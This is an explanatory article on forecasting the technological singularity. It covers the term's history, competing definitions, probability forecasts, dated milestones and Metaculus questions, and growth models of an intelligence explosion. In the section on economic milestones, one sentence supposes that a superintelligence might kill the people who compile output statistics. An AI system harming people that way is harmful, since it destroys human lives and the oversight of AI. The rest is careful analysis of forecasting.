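# Forecasting the Technological Singularity: Dates, Expert Opinion and the Limits of Predicting What Follows

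## What "the singularity" means and what a forecast of it consists of

The technological singularity, often just "the singularity", is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence beyond the human level changes the course of history so much that earlier expectations no longer hold. Nobody knows whether this will happen. People who expect it disagree about the date by decades, and some of them think nobody can know anything in advance about life afterward. They also use the word for different things, sometimes within a single argument, so a predicted date means little until the reader knows which meaning applies.

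### How the word got its meaning

Writers on the future took the term "singularity" from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it is a point where a function has no defined value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where physicists can no longer use the known laws to calculate what happens.

Histories of the singularity usually start with one sentence about John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and worked on early computers. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published in 1958, his friend Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The sentence does not mention machines more intelligent than people, and it is Ulam's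 summary of the conversation, not a direct quotation. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. A page later, Ulam compares von Neumann's way of foreseeing political events to "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where they know it. This technique cannot extend a function to an essential singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks himself, though it is tempting to do so.

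The statistician Irving John Good introduced intelligent machines to this discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (as reproduced on the website organism.earth), and claimed that human survival depended on building one early. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good called the runaway improvement he expected an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI systems, with each gain making the next one faster.

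Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. The SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry quotes an interview in which he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest printed use in that entry is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in the column that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He complained, partly as a novelist, that to set a story more than a century ahead he now needed a nuclear war in between, or readers would not find the world intelligible.

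Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case at length for a NASA symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He names four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, any of which would be enough: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He cites Ulam's sentence but distinguishes his own idea from it, because von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thinks that without it the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb.

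Later discussion often dropped that condition. Stewart Brand, a writer on technology and long-term thinking, reported in *The Singularity* (1999) that many people had adopted Vinge's term as shorthand for accelerating and converging technology. He also noted that some believers in nanotechnology expected tiny self-copying machines to bring about the turning point, without a superhuman mind to start it.

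The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to make the word popular, and he made acceleration the centre of it. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as "a future period" of very rapid change, whereas Vinge describes it as a point. (Kurzweil also prints Ulam's summary as von Neumann's own words and reads exponential growth into it.) Kurzweil holds that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. His best-known number follows from this assumption. He calculates that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, a thousand times as much as the twentieth century brought. The factor of a thousand comes from ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so its size is not evidence that progress has a single rate or that the rate doubles on schedule.

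An exponential curve also has no point at which anything breaks. The "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil says growth turns explosive, moves with the scale of the graph, and sits near the right-hand edge whether the graph shows ten doublings or a hundred. Kurzweil acknowledges that growth rates stay finite, and in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend so large a change with their present intelligence. He expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to keep up, which makes his singularity much less opaque than Vinge's.

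### Three claims under one name

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, was annoyed enough by the confusion over the term "singularity" to sort it out in a short essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work. He found three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

He called the first accelerating change. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up further technological progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil is the chief advocate.

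Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole beyond which light cannot escape. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what such a mind would do requires a mind at least as good.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school, which is based on the loop that Good described. Its strong claim is that if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process will reach superintelligence before physical limits stop it. A nuclear chain reaction grows in the same way when each splitting atom splits, on average, more than one other. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field.

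Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, extending today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both other schools. An event horizon would make the extension useless, and an intelligence explosion would make progress stop following the curve as soon as machines took over the work.

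Computer chip design is a convenient test case because all three claims can be made about it, and each could be true even if the other two were false.

The first scenario involves only accelerating change. Chips improve at a steadily rising pace for the rest of the century, human engineers do all the designing with ever better tools, and no machine ever outthinks them. Analysts correctly predict the date of the next advance by extending the curve.

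Now suppose that chips have improved slowly and linearly for decades when somebody builds a machine far more intelligent than any engineer. Nobody understands its decisions in business and politics, and the best forecasters do no better than chance. But each further gain in intelligence requires ten times the resources of the last, and the machine never manages to build a successor. This scenario has an event horizon without accelerating progress before it or an intelligence explosion after it.

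An intelligence explosion could happen without a long accelerating trend or an unpredictable outcome. In a hypothetical case, after decades of slow progress, a machine designs a chip that runs a better designer, which then designs the next chip, and each round takes half as long as the one before. Nobody could have predicted the start from a long historical curve. The owners could not have drawn any of the circuits, but they predicted where the process would end and what would come of it because they knew the machines' goal, the most computation per unit of energy, and roughly where physics sets the limit.

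These are toy cases, and in reality several of the claims could be true together, or all of them could be false. But the cases show that evidence for one sense is weak evidence for the others. For instance, a century of falling computing prices bears directly on accelerating change but doesn't settle whether a machine can build its successor.

Yudkowsky also objected to definitions from which nothing follows. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the time when technological development is fastest. He accepted, in effect, that there must be such a time, but questioned why it would matter. He also believed that Vinge coined the word and that the event horizon was its original meaning. This is defensible for the meaning that now dominates, but Ulam's sentence is 25 years older than Vinge's *Omni* column and is closer in meaning to accelerating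 change.

### A spread of probability over years

The pioneers stated their expectations in three forms. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, Vinge said he would be surprised by a date before 2005 or after 2030, and Kurzweil names a single year, 2045. Good gave no probability for the years after 2000, Vinge did not say how surprised he would be, and a single year gives no indication of uncertainty. Taken literally, a single-year forecast is almost certainly wrong, because even a very good forecaster could hardly give any one year more than a small chance.

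A full forecast divides 100% of the probability between the years in which the event could happen and the possibility that it never does. Vinge wrote that "maybe it won't happen at all", in which case people would see hardware improvements level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. In comments from 2003, included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added what he then considered the strongest reason for doubt, that people might build powerful enough hardware but never manage to organise it into a superhuman mind. He did not estimate the probability of either possibility.

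At the end of 2026, a hypothetical forecaster might give the event a 10% chance of happening by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 20% chance of never happening. That leaves a 30% chance that it happens after 2045. These figures do not determine how the probability is spread within each period, so the table shows one possible distribution.

| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Average chance per year | Chance that it has happened by the end |
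|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 4% | 30% |
| 2036–2045 | 20% | 2% | 50% |
| 2046–2100 | 30% | about 0.5% | 80% |
| Never | 20% | – | – |

Her median date is 2045, the year by which she gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Her single most likely year is much earlier. Suppose that within 2031 to 2035, the period she considers most likely, she gives 5% to 2033 and less to each of the other years. Then 2033 is her most likely year, twelve years before the median, even though she thinks there is a 95% chance that the event will not happen that year. The two dates differ because the most likely year depends only on where the probability is most concentrated, while the median also depends on how much probability falls later. The small probabilities she gives to years after 2045 and the 20% she gives to "never" therefore make the median later without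 changing the most likely year.

A headline that gives only "the expected date" could mean the forecaster's likeliest year (2033), her median date (2045), or her median date assuming the event does happen (2040). The last is 2040 because she gives the event an 80% chance of ever happening, and her cumulative probability reaches half of that, 40%, in that year. She canngive an average date, because one of the possible values is "never". If she raised the probability of "never" to 60% and reduced everything else in proportion, her chance by 2045 would fall to 25%. She would then have no median date, because her total probability would never exceed 40%, but her likeliest year would still be 2033.

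A forecast of the singularity should change as years pass without it. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 50% chance of happening by 2045, a 30% chance of happening later and a 20% chance of never happening. If 2045 ends without it and she has learned nothing else, the last two possibilities keep their 30-to-20 ratio, so she should now give them 60% and 40%. This outcome wouldn't show that her original forecast was wrong, because she had given it a 50% chance.

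One way to judge forecasts is by their calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred different events and about seventy of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level. If only fifty happen, she is overconfident. But good calibration doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a weatherman who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

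Judging calibration also requires a complete list of forecasts with their probabilities, which people rarely remember. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but that after the war he mistakenly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once. If "extremely likely" meant 90%, a well-calibrated person would be wrong about one such forecast in ten, so this error alone doesn't show whether he was well calibrated.

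The difficulty is worse for the singularity, which can happen at most once. A forecaster can only demonstrate calibration on other questions, and someone then has to judge whether that skill carries over to this one.

### Two separate questions

A forecast of the singularity can address whether and when it will come or what life would be like afterwards, and a person can be confident about either while having no idea about the other. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000, but he asked of later machines, designed by other machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge gave a range of years for the event but admitted that he had only analogies to offer for the month after it.

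Forecasts of the arrival and of the aftermath also rely on different evidence. People can study past technologies, present trends and the records of earlier forecasters to estimate when the singularity will arrive, but to predict the aftermath they have to ask how much a mind can foresee about what a more capable one will do. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, it rules out a detailed picture of the aftermath but not an ordinary forecast of the date, because the arrival lies on the near side of the horizon. Forecasting the date still requires an event that observers would recognise when it happened, and "older expectations fail" is too vague to score.

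## Milestones that can be dated

Suppose two people bet in 2026 on whether the singularity will come by 2040. In 2040, machines write nearly all software and half the office jobs have gone, but people still vote and pay rent. One bettor says that older expectations have failed, and the other says that they have mostly held. Both readings fit the definition, and no new fact would settle the bet, because the bettors never agreed on which observations would decide it.

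Forecasters get around this by predicting a milestone, a defined event that stands in for the singularity or a step towards it. They also write resolution criteria, the rules for later judging whether the forecast was true or false. The investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, Air Street Capital, publish predictions every autumn and grade them a year later. Under their rule in the State of AI Report (2026), each prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". It also helps to name the source of the evidence and who will decide disputed cases.

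*AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the State of AI Report, scores the report's own past predictions, only some of which set a numerical threshold. In 2018 the report predicted, without a threshold, that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion without major alternatives. A year later it marked this "partial" and added, "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this." In 2025 it predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI shopping agents, and that advertising spending on AI agents would reach $5 billion. The report recorded a miss because it could establish neither figure.

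A milestone precise enough for outsiders to score is never quite the same event as the singularity people care about, so either can happen without the other.

### Ability, labour, output and test scores

Capability milestones concern what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. The usual ones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted this RAND report, and people checked and revised it.

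A panel could settle such a claim by giving randomly chosen tasks from many occupations to the system and to experienced workers, then comparing the results blind. It would first have to decide whether "most" means most tasks, most working hours or most wages, and that choice could shift the date by years. Superintelligence is harder to judge, at least where nobody can check the answer. A chess player knows when he has lost, but a panel might need twenty years to find out whether strange advice about a peace treaty was brilliant or terrible.

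These definitions often leave out cost. A machine that matched any engineer but cost a million dollars an hour to run could count as AGI and would change very little. It is also possible that a system better than everyone at designing AI, but bad at most other work, could start an intelligence explosion before it met them.

Automation milestones mark when machines could take over, or have taken over, every human task, every occupation or AI research itself. Actual replacement is easier to measure, because statisticians can count the jobs that have disappeared, while nobody keeps figures on jobs that machines could do and don't. But under that criterion, a law that only humans may be judges would prevent full automation, however much else had changed. Even similar-sounding milestones can produce very different forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the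 median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Automating AI research comes closest to the loop that Good described. Benaich's team predicts that in 2027 an autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), rates this prediction hard to grade because nobody has said who decides what counts as winning.

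Partial automation is easier to measure but harder to interpret. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an internal index at the AI company Anthropic, which found that its model Claude led 26% of the measured research and development work on models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Researchers still set the tasks and supervised. Some forecasters date a narrower step, the automated coder, but *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) points out that coding is only one part of AI research and takes up less of the staff's time as machines take it over. Even complete automation might not bring a singularity if each improvement required far more resources than the last. And a company's models may be improving one another quickly even if its research is not fully automated because a manager still approves every experiment.

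Economists would probably rather look at results. A common economic milestone is growth in world output of 30% in a year. At the recent rate of roughly 3%, output doubles in about 23 years, while at 30% it would double in less than three. Official statistics would show, after a delay, whether the milestone had been reached, provided the forecaster had specified how to adjust for inflation and convert currencies, and whether a single such year is enough.

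Output figures don't show who gets the income, and they leave out most of what people receive free. Output might grow 30% in a year because factories were reopening after a catastrophe, or because fairly unintelligent robots were good at building more robots. A superintelligence might also not show up in the figures, because regulators might keep it out of the economy for years or because it might kill the people who compile them.

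Company revenue is a poor substitute for world output. Wiblin calculates that Anthropic's revenue would equal the world's current output in early 2028 if it kept growing at its recent pace, though he does not take the extrapolation seriously. In May 2026 the company's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, less than 0.05% of world output.

A test-based milestone is a list of named exams or benchmarks with a pass mark for each. It is the easiest kind of milestone to settle, but it leaves out everything that isn't on the list. Developers can also tailor their systems to the tests. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. They also report that researchers have found test material from widely used benchmarks in training data.

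High scores may not carry over to jobs. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In a group of tasks where a model succeeds about 50% of the time, it always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. An employer would still need people for the tasks the model never completes.

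### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of its users. It has run two test-based questions since 2020, and people often quote both as forecasts of "AGI". The easier one now concerns the first "weakly general AI" system, but under an earlier title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it had no "weakly" in it. In that version, a single system must be able to:

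- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" is;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
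- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the controls alone, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", rather than four specialist programs joined together. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. A direct demonstration would settle the question, as would a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could do all this. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses take a vote. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the verdict comes later.

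Metaculus judges that a typical college-educated person could easily complete all four tasks, so a system could pass without changing history much. A model could also transform science and still fail because nobody had trained it on an old video game. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, one bettor gave *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" rule as the reasons for betting against. This is only one person's opinion, but neither obstacle concerns reasoning, language or mathematics.

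The harder question concerns the first "general AI" system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its opening criterion, a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges are told to ask difficult questions. The system must also answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and control robotic hardware well enough to assemble a detailed model car.

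Even Metaculus' criteria for strong AGI may be too lenient. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator won't consider the system that settles the Metaculus question to be AGI. The creator worried about a rigid model that could not create new capabilities for itself.

The next table gives the median dates at several points in time for two Metaculus questions from 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The March 2026 figure comes from a page preserved by Longterm Wiki, and the July 2026 figures come from Metaculus' list of its AGI questions.

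| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |

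Both medians have moved later, by about 22 months for the easier question and two and a half years for the harder one. Sarma and colleagues found forecasts moving earlier across several methods. That is true of the past five years as a whole, but these two medians have moved later since the start of 2025.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the forecasters have become gloomier about AI. At the end of 2024 they gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by September 2025, 50% by October 2026 and 75% by May 2029. If one draws straight lines between those points, about 45% of the probability lay before 26 July 2026, and that time has gone by without the event. If the forecasters had learned nothing else and merely rescaled the remaining probabilities, their new median would fall around the beginning of 2029, some months later than the one they actually gave. The same rough calculation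 for the harder question gives a date in 2033, against an actual median of October 2032. So the passing of time can account for the whole delay, and other news may even have pulled the dates slightly earlier. (The crowd also grew and changed over this period, so the calculation is no more than a plausibility check.)

In July 2026 the two medians were about four years and two months apart. Nearly all of that gap must come from the definitions, since both questions appeared on the same website, drew crowds of similar size, and had almost the same wording apart from the criteria. The medians alone aren't enough to tell how much of the gap is due to the robot requirement and how much to the tougher Turing test.

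But four years is small compared with the uncertainty within a single definition. In February 2025, the middle half of the probability for the harder question spanned more than eleven years, from October 2026 to April 2038. Agreeing on a definition would therefore remove only part of the disagreement about dates, as Sarma and colleagues also conclude.

The milestones' labels don't guarantee that their forecast dates fall in a sensible order. An older snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives a median of October 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032 for general AI. A linked question on the same page gives a median of 42.2 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to October 2027 puts superintelligence in the spring of 2031, more than a year before "general" AI. This calculation is rough, because medians don't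 strictly add up and different people may have answered each question.

### Three claims from 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* defines the singularity as the hypothetical moment when technology surpasses human intelligence and control. Three days later, Altman said on another podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt, which assumes that people can still set the pace. He can therefore hardly have meant that technology had already surpassed human control.

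If Altman meant an intelligence explosion, the public evidence does not support his remark. In the same week, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition stating that the leading companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research", which implies they had not yet done so. As late as October, Benaich wrote that sustained, fully autonomous recursive improvement "remains to be demonstrated". If Altman meant a period of very fast change, like Kurzweil's, he may well be right, but he named no observation that would have shown him wrong.

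The dispute over OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra began with its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of the environments, but the best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which the foundation published on 3 September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web objected in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

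Testing the whole system is reasonable, because customers use a model together with its surrounding software, or harness, and people take notes too. But comparing models from different companies requires holding the harness constant, so the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. A forecast made in August that "an AI system will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 this year" would have come true with one harness and remained open with the other, unless it specified which harness counted.

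Neither number is enough to determine whether Astra is AGI. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and the Spanish newspaper Expansión (2026), in *AGI has arrived*, reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim. Even a perfect score would only show that a system can work out unfamiliar games of this kind as well as people can. That ability is impressive, and the rise from 0.5% in six months is remarkable, but most definitions of AGI also cover many kinds of work that are nothing like games.

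In October Benaich's team published nine predictions for the following twelve months. Eight describe an event, such as a new rule from Visa or Mastercard on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. The ninth reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Neither the prediction page nor Benaich's launch essay defines AGI, and Lee reports that the only explanation given is that AI is progressing very fast. By the team's own standard, the prediction lacks a threshold and arguably a named event. Its deadline is also unclear, because a system announced in November 2027 would fall within that year but presumably after the next report is published.

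Lee expects that a year from now some people will say AGI is already here and others will say it is far off, and nobody will be able to prove either side wrong. He also argues that the omission by Benaich's team might be the more honest course, because experts disagree about what AGI is and the choice of definition largely determines the date. But the team could have given several definitions with a date for each, which would have shown readers how much the date depends on the definition.

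## Whether an intelligence explosion will happen

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. He left several assumptions unstated, for instance that the better machine can also improve on itself and that the improvements don't shrink. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separated the steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, so that critics can say which one they reject:

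1. Before long there will be AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that there will be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a war or a ban, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades or years. "Within centuries" is an upper limit, so the argument allows for AI++ arriving as early as next year, though the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) took it to mean that AI++ will not arrive in the lifetime of anyone alive today.

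### Whether machines will reach the human level

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it, or reproduce its workings on a computer. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. Whether the resulting machine would be conscious doesn't matter here, because the argument concerns what it can do, such as design excellent chips.

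Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, returned to his earlier doubt that people would ever learn to "do the software". In the scenario he imagined, projects meant to exploit more powerful computers fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers lose interest in faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and hardware stagnates without having reached any physical limit. In 2040, ageing nerds wander around retirement homes asking where the singularity is. (Vinge still considered a singularity the likeliest outcome short of catastrophe.)

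So far, events have not matched the symptoms Vinge expected to see if the singularity failed to happen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Vinge's first symptom was that creating software would remain a job for software engineers, yet The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that a model now does most of the company's programming.

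Current doubts are mostly about language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy (2026) in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He has long argued that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, and that they learn this poorly from text. Gary Marcus argues that language models are unreliable in situations unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games weaken that argument, though games give quick, clear feedback that most work doesn't.

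Chalmers's first premise could be true even if both men are right about language models, because it only requires some method to work within centuries. Their doubts matter more for the near future. The systems that now help with AI research are language models, so if there is a limit to how capable these models can become, it will also limit the current feedback loop until somebody finds a different kind of system.

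### Whether each machine can build a better one

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers expects engineers to use an extendible method, meaning one they can improve to get a more intelligent system, for example by adding computing power or improving the training algorithm. Human reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't adjust the process to get a child more intelligent than everyone else. Brain emulation is a harder case because a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, though it could run faster.

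In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) objects that thinking faster is not the same as being more intelligent. A dog that thought much faster would still not play chess. That is true, but the comparison is less convincing for a machine that already matches a good engineer. In a month, a thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do more than 800 years of one engineer's work, and some of that work could go into designing a more intelligent machine.

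Walsh also distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster cannot write a better chess program. This is a sound objection to any argument that infers self-improvement from general cleverness. But Good's argument is about skill at designing machines, and people can test AI systems for that directly.

The third premise is that the improvement repeats. Chalmers bases it on his proportionality thesis, which the essay *Why AI may not foom* quotes: increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". If each generation of machines is 10% better than the last, then after 73 generations the machines are a thousand times better than at the start. But if the first gain is 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about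 21% better.

Even if the thesis is true, it may not produce an explosion. *Why AI may not foom* turns it into a growth equation whose solution is exponential, meaning growth by the same percentage every year. Intelligence would eventually reach superintelligence at that steady rate. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase, so his conclusion also depends on each generation of AI following quickly after the last.

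In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that leading defenders of the hypothesis have not justified their assumptions about growth. One defender he criticizes is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treats the speed of progress as effort divided by "recalcitrance", the problem's resistance to that effort. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom suggested that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months, and inferred that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to a system's power.

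If human effort stays constant and growth is exponential, a system that is twice as capable gains twice as much per year, so its resistance to improvement must have halved. If the system supplies the effort itself, doubling its capability also doubles the effort, so it improves four times as fast and its growth is explosive.

Thorstad replies that intelligence did not double on that schedule, although hardware did. He argues that hardware improvements over the past fifty years have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. He is right that transistor counts don't measure intelligence, but his own claim also depends on a choice of scale. If every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points to a chess program's rating, the gains look small in points, but each one multiplies the program's odds of winning.

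### The growth condition

Economists have a simple equation for whether improvements speed one another up:

dA/dt = A^φ · L^λ

A is the level of AI technology, for example how efficiently algorithms turn computing power into useful work, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling L makes progress about 1.74 times as fast. The exponent φ (phi) measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if they help on balance, and negative if the remaining ideas become hard enough to find that progress slows. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time whenever φ is below 1.

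If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A also doubles L, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Apart from a constant, the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(λ + φ). Percentage growth accelerates only if λ + φ exceeds 1.

If the sum is 1.2, integrating the equation shows that each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine. The series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … adds up to about 7.7, so the curve reaches infinity after about 7.7 years. If the sum is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

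| λ + φ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Time to grow about 1,000,000-fold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | 101 years | never |

In the slowest case, AI technology still improves a thousandfold in twenty years. That could transform the world without any explosion.

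The fact that ideas get harder to find, which critics often point out, doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. As long as φ is below 1, the condition is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) being greater than 1. In a period of steady growth, that ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, which people can estimate from history. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, found that keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers therefore doubled about four times while density doubled roughly twenty times, so the ratio was about five, well above 1 even though ideas had become far harder to find.

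Chips could have set off an intelligence explosion only if a chip with twice as many transistors supplied twice as much research labour, and Thorstad disputes that it does.

Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1 for AI algorithms. They use an estimate that algorithms need a third as much computing each year to get the same result, and assume that research effort triples each year. This would put λ + φ close to 1, on the border between the two kinds of growth.

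### Limits on computing power and experiments

AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. Automated researchers would therefore have to share a limited number of chips to test their ideas.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.4, which add up to 1.2. Suppose too that labour and experimental computing contribute equally to research effort, and that the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of 2, so labour contributes only half of λ. The exponent falls to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and progress slows instead of exploding. If every researcher needed a fixed quota of chips, extra researchers would add nothing once all the chips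 were in use. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments, and they describe it as inconclusive.

Better models bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips to build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could make the acceleration self-sustaining even if the algorithms alone could not, though they expect it to be slower. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks shortages of energy and chips are unlikely to stall progress, because it sees no flattening so far. That is weak evidence, since an S-shaped curve doesn't flatten in its early part either.

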